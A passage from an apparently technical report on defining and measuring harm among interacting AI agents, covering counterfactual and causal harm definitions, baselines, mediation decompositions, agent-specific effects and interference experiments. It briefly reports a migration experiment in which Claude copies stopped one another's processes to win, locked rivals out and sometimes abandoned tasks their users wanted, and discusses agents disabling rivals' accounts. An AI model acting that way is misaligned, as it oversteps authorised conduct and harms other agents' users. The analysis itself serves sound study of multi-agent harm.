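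### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that under this formula, an agent can never do harm by taking the default action. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines in giving a patient a drug, and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives a harm of zero.

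They instead use a default utility d, a level below which an outcome can count as harm. Their definition is also contrastive, which means that it asks whether one action rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. Taking action x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** Both x and o actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if these had kept their actual values and x′ had replaced x, the outcome would have been o′.
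- **AC3.** No part of x is superfluous, so no smaller set of events satisfies the first two conditions.

Action x then harms the victim if, for some alternative x′ and outcome o′:

- **H1.** The utility of o is below d.
- **H2.** Taking x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and o is worse for the victim than o′.

There is "strict harm" if a further condition holds:

- **H3.** The actual outcome o is no better for the victim than the outcome that x′ would really have led to, with no variables held at their actual values.

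### Pre-emption and failure to benefit

The counterfactual and causal definitions give different results when something else would have done the same damage. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him anyway hits his body. If the default is no heart attack, the heart attack does not count as harm under the counterfactual formula, because Batman would have died regardless. It does count as harm under the causal definition, because AC2 allows the investigator to hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, and he would then have lived without the heart attack.

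Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a version of their formula that counts only some causal routes. When Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they leave out the route by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's. Beckers and colleagues object that an investigator can tailor the result because there is no rule for choosing the routes. Richens and colleagues reply that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous, and that the investigator has to specify which effects the question covers. That seems reasonable as long as the investigator specifies them before doing the calculation.

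A definition can also mistake a failure to benefit someone for harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs and then keeps them. Neither definition has to count this as harm, because the causal definition can set the default utility at having no clubs, and the other can treat keeping them as the default action. But Richens and colleagues extend the example. Alice decides not to give Bob a golf club, unaware that Eve plans to rob him and would not dare to if he were holding one. Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than the utility of being robbed. But then Alice's decision also meets H1 and H2, so the causal definition finds that she harmed Bob too.

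The disagreement arises because the causal definition uses one standard for the outcome, whoever contributed to it, while the default action can differ for each contributor. Setting a default for each contributor is usually better for studying AI agents. An agent that sees a bug in another's code and says nothing shouldn't automatically get the same verdict as one that planted the bug. If the silent agent's job was to report bugs, the investigator can make reporting the default. The doctor's case can be handled similarly. Richens and colleagues don't require the default to be what the doctor ought to do, so an investigator can compare the prescription with no treatment.

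The causal definition is also harder to apply because it requires searching through every alternative action and every set of variables that one might hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that this search is intractable in general, but expect practical models to have few variables. To apply the definition to language-model agents, someone would first have to reduce an incident to a few options.

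### Adding up harm across probabilities and individuals

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), turn their definition into an amount:

harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u is utility. They take the largest value over all the alternatives that satisfy the causal conditions. Suppose that the customary tip is $20 but Alice has only $5 in cash, at a restaurant that takes only cash tips. If she leaves $1, the harm to the waiter is worth $4 and not $19, because she could not have left more than $5. The same rule would be sensible for an agent that gives up less of a shared resource than it could.

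Under this method, Treatment 1 causes harm in 16% of cases and Treatment 2 in 20%, compared with 0% and 10% under the counterfactual formula. Treatment 1 now counts as harmful when a patient who receives it dies but would have survived with Treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues argue that using no treatment as the default has an absurd consequence, since a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody and should therefore prefer this to Treatment 2. But Richens and colleagues judge each option by its average utility minus its harm multiplied by a weight λ, rather than by harm alone. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment is the better choice only if λ is above 3.

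The simplest way to combine harms across possible outcomes is to multiply each by its probability and add the results. Even then, the default can determine which option does less harm. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery gives a full cure, with a utility of 1, but has a small probability p of killing the patient. If the default utility d is 1, the expected harm is 0.5 for the drug and p for surgery. If d is 0.5 because the patient has become used to the drug, the expected harm is zero for the drug and 0.5p for surgery.

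Beckers and colleagues also consider replacing the probabilities with weights, because people tend to ignore small familiar risks, such as a fatal car crash, and exaggerate frightening ones, such as a terrorist attack. These weights may help to predict which policies people will accept, but they would be a poor way to estimate how much damage a group of agents does. The actual probabilities are more informative for that purpose.

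Adding harms across individuals raises a question of fairness. A hospital could save five patients by killing one healthy person for organs. Beckers and colleagues point out that, under a suitable default, the killing harms that person, while letting the patients die of their illnesses harms nobody. They also propose a penalty α whenever a group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than β. An investigator could use this penalty to distinguish a scheduler that delays ten agents by an hour each from one that delays a single agent by ten hours.

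With AI agents, it is also unclear whom to count. An operator who splits one task among ten agents could make a single failure look like ten harms. It would usually be better to count harms by task or user than by agent.

Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be a range. Outcomes worse than the range are harms, outcomes better than it are benefits, and outcomes within it are neither. This could be useful for agents whose results vary between identical runs. If a job normally takes 50 to 70 minutes, an agent whose job took 65 minutes was not necessarily harmed.

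### Objections and later definitions

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that comparing options two at a time can lead in a circle. They define counterfactual harm by the probability that a patient does worse, regardless of how much worse. In their invented tuberculosis trials, strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment. A doctor who switched whenever benefit was at least as probable as harm would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment.

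This is less of a problem for the formula of Richens and colleagues because it includes the size of each loss. On one of the utility scales that Sawant and Stensrud use, all three options have the same average utility, so expected harm and expected benefit are equal in every comparison. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities directly, an approach they call interventionist harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that, under the minimal assumptions of Mueller and Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm.

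Average utility has a practical advantage for studies of agents because researchers can estimate it from replays without assuming how two versions of a run correspond. But it can hide losses to particular victims. For example, a new scheduler might speed up most agents while starving a few. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the action that is better on average and measures its "harm rate", the proportion of individuals who do worse under it than under the alternative. This definition still requires a comparison action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise measures a decision's harm against a baseline decision that led to a harmless outcome.

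### Scales for an AI victim

These formulas require only a ranking of outcomes, so they apply even if the victim has no feelings. Beckers and colleagues note that the ranking need not be the victim's own. For example, one might use a parent's view of what is good for a child to judge whether the parent harms the child by refusing it ice cream. An investigator can similarly rank an AI agent's outcomes by what its user wanted.

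| Scale | What it detects well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Failures that matter to the user | Misses delays and damage to later tasks |
| Expected return | Later losses as well as immediate ones | Needs a scoring rule, which working agents rarely have |
| Resources and permissions | Lockouts, as soon as they happen | Counts the loss of access that an agent didn't need or shouldn't have had |
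| Integrity of memory | False information, before anyone acts on it | Needs an independent record of what is true |
| Interests of the people served | Damage that matters outside the network | Slow to measure, and people's interests can conflict |

Integrity is different from stability. Replacing a false entry in B's memory with a true one improves the memory, but HARP's score would count any resulting change in B's outputs as harm.

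An agent's success can also conflict with people's interests. If an agent blocks the account of another agent whose task is to send fraudulent invoices, it hinders that agent but protects the people who would have been defrauded. An agent may also willingly give up its task when its user would have objected, as in some of the truces in Anthropic's migration experiment, so an agent's consent is weak evidence that nobody lost anything.

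Task success is probably still the best main measure of harm, provided it also covers delays and later tasks. Lost permissions and corrupted memory are better used as early warnings, since they often come before a failed task. The interests of people outside the network need a separate assessment, because it may be right to stop an agent even when stopping it harms the agent in the functional sense.

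### Stopping a runaway process

Suppose agent B has saved ten hours of work and has one more hour unsaved. One of its processes gets stuck and starts to fill a shared disk. If the disk fills up, B loses all eleven hours. Agent A stops the process, and B loses only the unsaved hour.

Measured in hours kept, B's outcome is 10. It would have been 0 if A had done nothing, so with inaction as the default, A caused no harm and a benefit of 10. If A could have warned B in time for it to save all 11 hours, then with a warning as the default, A caused a harm of 1.

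The causal definition, with a default utility of 11, gives a harm of 1 even if A's only options were to stop the process or do nothing. The disk didn't fill up, so AC2 allows the investigator to hold that fixed, and B would then have kept all eleven hours if A had done nothing. But this isn't strict harm, because inaction would actually have left B with nothing. Beckers and colleagues give the same analysis of a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash. The manufacturer says the only alternative was the worse crash, while the injured driver says the car could have alerted him. No formula can settle their disagreement about which options the car had.

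A replay can show whether the disk would have filled up. If not, B lost an hour because of A, whichever of these comparisons is used. The agents in the migration experiment also stopped one another's processes. They did so to win, but that motive alone doesn't show that the processes posed no danger. An investigator would have to check what each process was about to do.

### Taking a resource that only one agent can use

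Suppose A and B both need the last free hour on a test server before a deadline. A takes it and succeeds, and B fails. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0.

If A had been absent, B would have had the server, so the harm to B is 1. But if another agent, D, was ahead of B in the queue, D would have taken the hour instead, and the harm to B is 0. Absence is therefore a natural baseline when two agents compete, but it gives odd results when a third is waiting. It also works badly when one agent depends on another's work. For example, without A's figure, C would place no order at all.

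If the baseline is authorised conduct, the harm depends on who had the right to the hour. The harm is 0 if the scheduler gave the hour to A, and 1 if A jumped ahead of B in the queue. Permissions don't reliably show who had the right, because an administrator account may let an agent cancel another's booking even though nobody decided that it should.

If neither agent had a better claim to the hour, a fair share would have been an even chance of getting it. By taking it without drawing lots, A reduced B's successes by 0.5 on average. A default utility of 0.5 gives the same number. This baseline seems the most reasonable when there are no rules, but it assumes that the two tasks matter equally. If A was fixing a security flaw and B was formatting a report, an equal chance would have been a poor way to allocate the server.

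### Incompatible tasks

More servers would have solved that problem, but they would not have helped the three Claude copies, which each had to migrate the same backend to a different language. Suppose harm is measured against a baseline in which each agent works undisturbed and all three succeed. At most one can succeed on the shared backend, so the total harm is at least 2, however well the agents behave. If they fight endlessly and none finishes, the total is 3, of which only 1 is avoidable.

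The table shows the combined loss of the Go and TypeScript agents, measured in expected successes, for three ways the conflict could end. It assumes that any agent could finish if the others let it, and that without the Rust agent the other two would have drawn lots.

| How the conflict ends | Each agent undisturbed | Rust agent absent | Fair draw among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair draw among three | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
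| Rust agent locks the others out | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Endless fight | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

The Rust agent could at least have been absent. But the size of the loss depends on what the other two agents would have done. If they would have fought endlessly anyway, the Rust agent caused them no loss. A replay with only those two agents could test this. Authorised conduct is a less useful standard here because each agent's instructions required it to make the others fail. That standard could still rule out particular methods, such as disabling a rival's account, if the operator had forbidden them.

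A fair draw is probably the best baseline for this case, but it works differently under the two definitions. Under the counterfactual definition, Go suffers no harm by losing a fair draw, because holding the draw was the default action. Under the causal definition with a default utility of 1/3, however, Go can count as suffering a harm of 1/3 simply by losing. This is a good reason to treat fairness as a rule about how agents should act rather than as a level of success each should reach.

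### Verdicts that survive a change of baseline

In every column of the table, the other two agents lose 2/3 less from a fair draw than from a lockout, because changing the baseline shifts the loss for each ending by the same amount. The choice of baseline therefore doesn't affect comparisons of average loss between two ways of acting, though it often affects whether an agent is judged to have done harm. It can also affect comparisons that ignore gains above the baseline, as the choice between the drug and surgery shows. Changing the scale can alter comparisons too. If lost permissions matter and unfinished tasks don't, an endless fight in which everyone keeps their accounts is better than a lockout.

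Some acts are harmful whichever baseline is used. If one agent deletes another's finished work for no reason, the second agent is worse off than if the first had done nothing, been absent, acted as authorised or left it a fair share, unless something else was about to delete the work anyway. Taking the last free hour on a server, or finishing a task that makes a rival's task impossible, is harmful on some baselines and harmless on others. In these cases, an investigator should choose a baseline before running the replays, and name it when reporting the loss. Otherwise, the investigator could too easily pick whichever baseline gives the expected verdict.

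## Separating direct from indirect effects

Once an investigator has chosen a baseline, the total effect of A's error on C is a single number, 0.64. That number doesn't show where to intervene. A check on B could prevent most of the damage if most of it reaches C through B's summary, but will prevent much less if the figure itself misleads C.

Researchers use the word "direct" in three ways. So far, this report has used it for an effect that doesn't pass through a named intermediary. That sense comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how causes produce their effects. In reinforcement learning, a direct effect is usually one on another agent's immediate reward rather than on the state that agent will face later. In experiments on networks, a direct effect is the effect of a unit's own treatment on that unit, and any effect from its neighbours is indirect.

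Suppose agent A deletes a file that agent C will need tomorrow. In a mediation analysis with agent B as the mediator, the effect on C is direct because it does not pass through B. In the reinforcement-learning sense, the effect is indirect because C loses no reward until tomorrow. In a network experiment, it is also indirect because it comes from A's action rather than from a treatment given to C. Two studies of the same events can therefore report different amounts of direct harm.

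### Splitting the effect of A's error

Let Y(a, m) be the probability that C's order fails when A's figure is a and B's summary is m, with 0 for right and 1 for wrong. Let M(a) be the summary that B writes after reading a. Mediation analysis then defines three effects:

controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m),

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))],

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

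The controlled direct effect of A's error is the change it causes in C's failure rate when B's summary is held fixed. If the summary is right, the error raises the rate from 0.05 to 0.25, an effect of 0.20. If the summary is wrong, the error raises it from 0.45 to 0.85, an effect of 0.40.

For the natural direct effect, B instead writes what it would have written after a right figure. This value can differ from one individual to the next, as Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015) explain in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. After a right figure, B would have been right in 90% of runs and wrong in 10%, so the natural direct effect is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22. For the natural indirect effect, C reads the right figure, but B writes what it would have written after a wrong one. B's error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and each of its errors adds 0.40, so the natural indirect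 effect is 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28.

With people, nobody can observe natural effects directly. A researcher can't make someone smoke while giving them the blood vessels they would have had as a non-smoker. With software agents, an investigator can often come close by showing B one version of A's file and C another:

| Figure that B reads | Figure that C reads | C's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.09 |
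| right | wrong | 0.31 |
| wrong | right | 0.37 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.73 |

The natural direct effect is 0.31 − 0.09 = 0.22, and the natural indirect effect is 0.37 − 0.09 = 0.28. This calculation works only if A's file and B's summary are the sole routes to C. If B also edits the file, or C asks B about the figure, the two versions will mix.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.50, which is 0.14 short of the total. The rest arises because A's error makes B's error more likely, and the two errors together do more damage than their separate effects added up. When both are wrong, the extra damage is 0.85 − 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.20, and A's error makes B's error more likely by 0.7, so the product is 0.14. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls this part mediated interaction. His four-way decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out, accounts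 for the whole 0.64:

| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect with B right | 0.25 − 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Reference interaction (B would have erred anyway) | 0.20 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Mediated interaction | 0.20 × 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.40 × 0.7 | 0.28 |

The data don't determine whether the 0.14 is direct or indirect. If it counts as direct, 44% of the total effect passes through B. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* counts this kind of term as indirect, and by that convention the share would be 66%. Another measure is how much of the effect disappears when B's summary is held constant, which is 69% if the summary is always right and 38% if it is always wrong. Because the "indirect share" depends on the convention, a report that gives one should name the convention it uses.

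Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, complain that statisticians often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance when it can be informative. In the stock network, mediated interaction is the damage that either of two repairs would prevent. Giving C a correct figure lowers its failure rate from 0.73 to 0.37, a reduction of 0.36. Making B respond as it would to a correct figure lowers the rate from 0.73 to 0.31, a reduction of 0.42. The reductions add up to 0.78, more than the total effect, because both include the 0.14 from mediated interaction. These two reductions are more useful than any percentage to someone choosing between the repairs.

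*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* points out that older methods hide the problem by assuming that the cause and the intermediary don't interact. Suppose an investigator fits a linear regression of C's failures on A's and B's errors without an interaction term. If A is wrong in half of all runs, the regression gives a direct effect of 0.27 and an indirect effect of 0.37. If A is wrong in 5% of runs, the estimates are 0.35 and 0.29. Both pairs add up to 0.64, so neither looks suspicious, but the larger effect changes from indirect to direct only because A errs less often.

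### Effects that pass through a particular agent

In longer tasks, an intermediary acts many times, and its later actions depend on what the others have done in the meantime. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) develops a measure for this situation. In its main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override each recommendation. Suppose the patient dies, and a different recommendation would probably have prevented the death. The other treatment may have been better, or it may have been so unsuitable that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen a good one.

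To measure the effect that passes through the clinician, the method uses three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds to it.
2. The AI makes its actual recommendation, and events unfold as they did.
3. The AI makes its actual recommendation and keeps to its actual later actions, but the clinician takes the actions from version 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the probability of survival in version 3 minus the actual outcome, which is 0 because the patient died. In general, for a recorded run τ and a chosen set of agents N,

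effect through N = P(outcome y in version 3 | τ) − 1[y occurred in τ],

where the last term is 1 if y occurred and 0 otherwise.

Version 1 is necessary because the clinician may respond to the patient's condition rather than to the AI's recommendation. For example, a clinician might take over whenever the patient becomes critical, whatever the AI advises. A conventional path-specific effect, which switches off some causal routes, blocks the new treatment's influence on the patient's condition, so this clinician never behaves differently and the measured effect is always zero. Triantafyllou and colleagues also considered leaving that route open, but the measure can then be positive for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

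The calculation depends on what the clinician would have done in this particular case and, as with counterfactual harm, average behaviour doesn't determine that. Suppose that in one run of the stock network, A's figure and B's summary were both wrong and C's order failed. B errs 80% of the time after a wrong figure and 10% of the time after a right one. If the runs in the 10% are all among those in the 80%, the probability that B would still have erred in this run given a right figure is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. But the 10% could instead all be runs in which B would have caught a wrong figure, perhaps because in those runs it distrusts every figure it sees. In that case, a right figure would certainly have led B to a right summary this time.

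Triantafyllou and colleagues resolve this with an assumption called noise monotonicity. The random part of each action or event is a number u, and the possible results have an order such that a higher u never gives a result lower in that order, whatever the inputs. In the stock network this selects the value 0.125. If only B's behaviour changes, C's order fails with probability

0.125 + 0.875 × 0.25/0.85 = 0.38,

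so the effect through B is a gain of 0.62 in C's chance of success. If B would certainly have been right, the gain is 0.71.

The researchers prove that, without further assumptions, even experiments generally can't determine the average version of the effect if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. They also prove that any process of the kind they study fits some model with noise monotonicity, so observed frequencies can't refute that assumption. A language model with the ordinary sampler described earlier satisfies the assumption exactly for each token, but the order then comes from the numbering of the model's vocabulary. Renumbering the tokens would change what the model "would have" written without changing its normal behaviour.

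To estimate the effect, the algorithm draws values of u consistent with the recorded run. For each draw, it computes version 1, records the chosen agents' actions, and inserts them into version 3. It then averages the outcomes and subtracts the actual outcome. The experiments used 100 draws for each estimate.

Triantafyllou and colleagues first tested this in a game where six agents move through a network and try to finish with two agents at each of three end points. In 500 failed games, they found 854 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. They knew the correct agent-specific effects because they had built the game. When their estimates of how often each agent acts at random were off by up to 0.05, the results were still fairly accurate. Assuming the wrong order for the moves "up", "down" and "straight" caused much larger errors, except when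 the assumed order was the exact reverse of the correct one, which leaves the same choices matched with each other.

In a sepsis simulator, researchers examined 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. A trust setting determined how readily the clinician accepted the AI's recommendations. With trust at 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so much of the apparent effect of those better recommendations depended on the clinician's response. At full trust, the clinician-specific effect fell to zero, as it should, while the path-specific effect remained positive. The researchers didn't know the simulator's true causal model and had to choose the orders, but five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar patterns.

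### Effects through agents and effects through the environment

The effects through agents and through the environment don't simply add up either. In the failed run of the stock network, a correct figure from A would have raised C's chance of success by 0.88 under noise monotonicity. Changing only B's behaviour gives 0.62, and changing only the figure that C reads, while B's summary stays wrong, gives 0.47. These add up to 1.09, which is impossible for a probability. The sum is too high because many of the same orders would be rescued by either change alone.

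Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, obtain parts that do add up:

total effect = effect through all later actions − reverse state-specific effect.

The reverse state-specific effect is the change in outcome if the agents respond to the alternative action but the environment doesn't. Here it is 0.62 − 0.88 = −0.26, so the total is 0.62 + 0.26 = 0.88. This formula counts the whole overlap as part of the effect through agents, which is reasonable but a matter of convention.

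In one simulated sepsis case, the patient would have had about an 82% chance of surviving if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. The decomposition attributes 45.6% of the override's effect to how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. The second part can also be traced to particular moments. In this case, knowing what the patient's condition would have been at step 13 after an override would have removed almost all the uncertainty about that part.

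The effects through each agent overlap when they are measured separately. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the simulator, the effects through the clinician and through the AI didn't add up to the effect through both, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The researchers therefore used Shapley values to divide the combined effect between the two agents.

These shares can be misleading for agents that act only by sending messages. In another experiment, a language model planned deliveries for two simulated robots. When the researchers forced one robot to pick up a different object, the planner sent it to a different destination. Yet the planner's share of the effect was zero, because the method holds the robot to its original movements when it tests the planner alone. Likewise, if C's order in the stock network counted as an agent's action instead of an outcome, C would get the whole effect and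 B none, although B's false summary misled C. For the same reason, an orchestrator that passes on a harmful instruction could be assigned no share of the harm.

### Experiments on live populations

The operator of a live platform usually can't rerun events and may have no good model of the agents. The operator can instead give randomly chosen agents a different setting and compare agents or groups within one run. The standard analysis of such experiments assumes that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers, in which one unit's behaviour influences the units connected to it, from competitive spillovers, in which a change for some units affects their rivals. AI agents that share a job queue are very likely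 to cause competitive spillovers.

Hudgens and Halloran proposed a solution in 2008, two-stage randomisation. The experimenter first assigns whole groups at random to different treatment rates, then randomises individuals within each group. Suppose an operator wants to test a setting that makes agents retry failed requests aggressively. Half of the teams get no such agents, and in each of the other teams half of the agents get the setting. The failure rates might be:

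| Agents | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Teams with no aggressive agents | 10% |
| Mixed teams, aggressive agents | 8% |
| Mixed teams, other agents | 30% |

Within mixed teams, aggressive agents fail 22 percentage points less often than their teammates, which is the direct effect of the aggressive setting. Agents without the setting fail 20 points more often when they have aggressive teammates. This increase is the indirect or spillover effect, and it measures the harm that agents cause one another. The average failure rate in mixed teams is 19%, up from 10%, but an operator who looked at only one mixed team would not see the rise and could easily conclude that every agent should have the setting.

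For small groups, *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) describes a simpler version. The experimenter selects half of the groups at random and treats one member of each. This design would suit a test of a single faulty agent, because the experimenter can compare the faulty agent's teammates with agents in teams without one.

Groups that overlap need another approach. With ten agents and two settings there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments, and each agent could in principle fare differently under every one. An exposure mapping reduces these to a few categories, such as whether an agent reads from at least one faulty agent. Aronow and Samii showed in 2017 how to estimate average outcomes for each category:

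average outcome at exposure d = (1/N) Σ 1[D_i = d] Y_i / P(D_i = d),

where D_i is agent i's exposure, Y_i is its outcome, and the sum runs over all N agents. Dividing by the probability of exposure corrects for the fact that well-connected agents are exposed more often. If each agent is faulty with probability 0.1, an agent that reads from five others has a 41% chance of exposure, while one that reads from a single agent has a 10% chance.

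The main danger is that a mapping omits a route of influence. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) explains that a mapping can merely define which comparison a researcher makes, or it can also express a belief about how influence travels. Mistakes matter when it expresses such a belief. A mapping based on which agents read each other's files could omit competition for bandwidth, as the graphs discussed earlier could. One safeguard, from *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026), is to test for spillover of any kind before relying on a mapping chosen in advance. Another, from *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (2026), is to avoid a mapping and assume more connections than probably exist.

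### Applications to AI agents

Applications to AI agents seem to be few and recent. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, consider a platform whose operator knows neither which accounts are bots nor who influences whom. Their model for the outcome of account i at time t is

Y_t^i = δ + τ W_t^i + Σ_j w_ij (α W_t^j + β Y_{t−1}^j + γ W_t^j Y_{t−1}^j) + noise.

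W is 1 for accounts that receive the treatment and 0 for the others. The τ term is the direct effect, and the sum is the influence of other accounts, including their earlier outcomes. Both δ and τ differ between humans and bots. The operator needs only an estimate of how likely each account is to be human, and fits the model to the average outcomes of groups with different mixtures of humans and bots.

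The researchers tested this on a simulated dating forum with 200 users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all of them, half as optimistic humans and half as cynical bots. The treatment replaced one of the four threads in a user's feed with a success story. This raised the simulated humans' engagement by 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 4 and lowered the bots' by 0.418, so the average effect was only 0.043. Standard estimators gave results near zero. With a reasonably good classifier, the new method estimated the effect on the simulated humans with an average error of 0.037.

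This is a useful warning that a change can hurt one kind of agent while barely affecting the average. But the method is poorly suited to identifying which agent caused harm, because it assumes that any one account's influence on another shrinks as the population grows. That assumption excludes the case where a single agent does most of the damage.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, instead switched interaction on or off. They gave eight copies of a Qwen model private briefs about how to divide a budget. The copies then talked for 30 rounds in some runs and not at all in others. Each copy answered a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after the run. Interaction increased the change in their answers by 0.917 points in one scenario and 0.912 in another, summed over five traits.

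Most of the effect of interaction may not be due to the other agents. When copies spent the 30 rounds writing alone, their answers changed by 0.688 and 0.713 points more than those of copies that did nothing. That is about three-quarters of the effect of interaction, and the remaining differences of 0.230 and 0.200 weren't statistically significant. Comparing agents together with agents alone therefore requires a control in which the lone agents do a similar amount of work. These results show influence but not harm, because a change in personality score doesn't make anyone worse off.

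Zheng and colleagues also conclude that each interacting group should count as one observation. In the worst case they found, treating the agents as independent would overstate the effective sample size by a factor of 1.91, so 64 agents in eight groups would provide about as much information as 34 independent agents. Each team in a two-stage experiment should likewise count as one observation.

### Long chains, feedback loops and memory

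*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that longer runs make it harder to trace a failure to its cause. Suppose, for example, that each agent in a chain reads only the previous agent's output and, like B, errs 80% of the time after an error and 10% of the time otherwise. The effect of the first error is then multiplied by 0.7 at each link, falling to 0.17 after five links and 0.028 after ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect by replay, we would need about 120 runs per arm after five links and about 4,400 after ten.

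If agents can read everything written before them, the error may not fade, because later agents see several outputs that repeat it. The number of routes from the first agent to the last also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 with ten intermediaries, which is too many to measure one by one. Naming one or two intermediaries that somebody could change is more practical.

Feedback loops are a separate problem because the mediation formulas assume that influence never returns to its source. In the stock network, C's failed order could change the stock level that A reports the next day. An investigator can treat A on Monday and A on Tuesday as separate variables, but then has to specify which days the question covers. As in any replay, the investigator also has to rerun the later days, a point that *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes about repeated games.

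On social platforms, feedback loops can make the effect of reaching more readers look like the effect of coordination. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) simulates agents that vote on one another's posts, and the votes determine what the others see. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared attacks from one source and from four sources that delivered the same number of harmful posts to readers. They found no reliable advantage for the four sources. If several coordinated agents do more damage than a single agent on a live platform, an investigator should therefore first check whether they reached more readers.

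Memory can make the delayed part of the harm larger than the immediate part. Suppose A writes a wrong figure on Monday and B saves it. From Tuesday A's figures are right, but B keeps writing summaries as if Monday's figure still held. C places one order a day, and each is now more likely to fail by the natural indirect effect, 0.28. If the saved figure survives each night with probability 0.9, the expected number of extra failures after Monday is

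0.28 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.28 × 9 = 2.52.

Monday itself adds only 0.64. An investigator who stopped measuring on Monday evening would find about a fifth of the damage.

Memory also undermines experiments that switch a setting on and off over time, because what agents saved during the "on" periods still affects them during the "off" periods. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes this as spillover across time rather than across users. A better test of B's memory is to copy the network on Monday night, delete the saved figure from one copy, and let both run for the rest of the week. If the network can't be copied but many agents have saved the same false entry, the operator could correct it for a random half of the teams first and compare their failures with those of the teams still waiting.

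## Dividing harm among several agents

Most of the methods so far change one agent at a time and measure the effect. That effect can be zero for every agent, even when the agents together caused all the harm.

Suppose B now counts the stock itself instead of relying on A's figure, so neither agent's error affects the other. C's order succeeds only if A's figure and B's summary are both right. In one recorded run both are wrong, and the order fails. It would still have failed if only one of them had been wrong. Under the "but-for" test, which courts also use, an error is a cause only if the failure would not have happened without it. Under this test, neither error counts as a cause, although the two errors are the only reason the order failed.

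Now suppose C needs only one of the two documents to be right. In the same run, correcting either document would have saved the order, so both agents count as causes under the test. If anything, the results for the two versions should be reversed, because an error by A is more dangerous in the first version, where it can ruin the order by itself.

### Actual causation

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a definition that handles such cases. Beckers and colleagues adapted its three conditions, AC1 to AC3, for their definition of harm. In brief, a set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened had X been different while some set of other variables W, possibly empty, kept its actual values. In addition, no smaller part of X may meet this condition.

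If either error alone is enough to ruin the order, the definition counts the two errors together as the cause and each one as "part of a cause". If the order fails only when both errors occur, each error is a cause by itself. The definition therefore gives both agents a causal role in either case, while distinguishing the cases.

As with Batman's heart attack, the set W matters when one agent causes a harm just before another would have. Suppose A deletes a file that C needs, and B's command to delete the same file arrives a second later, after the file is gone. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that B's command deleted nothing, the file would have survived without A's command, so A's command caused the loss. B's command did not, because the loss doesn't depend on it no matter which facts are held fixed.

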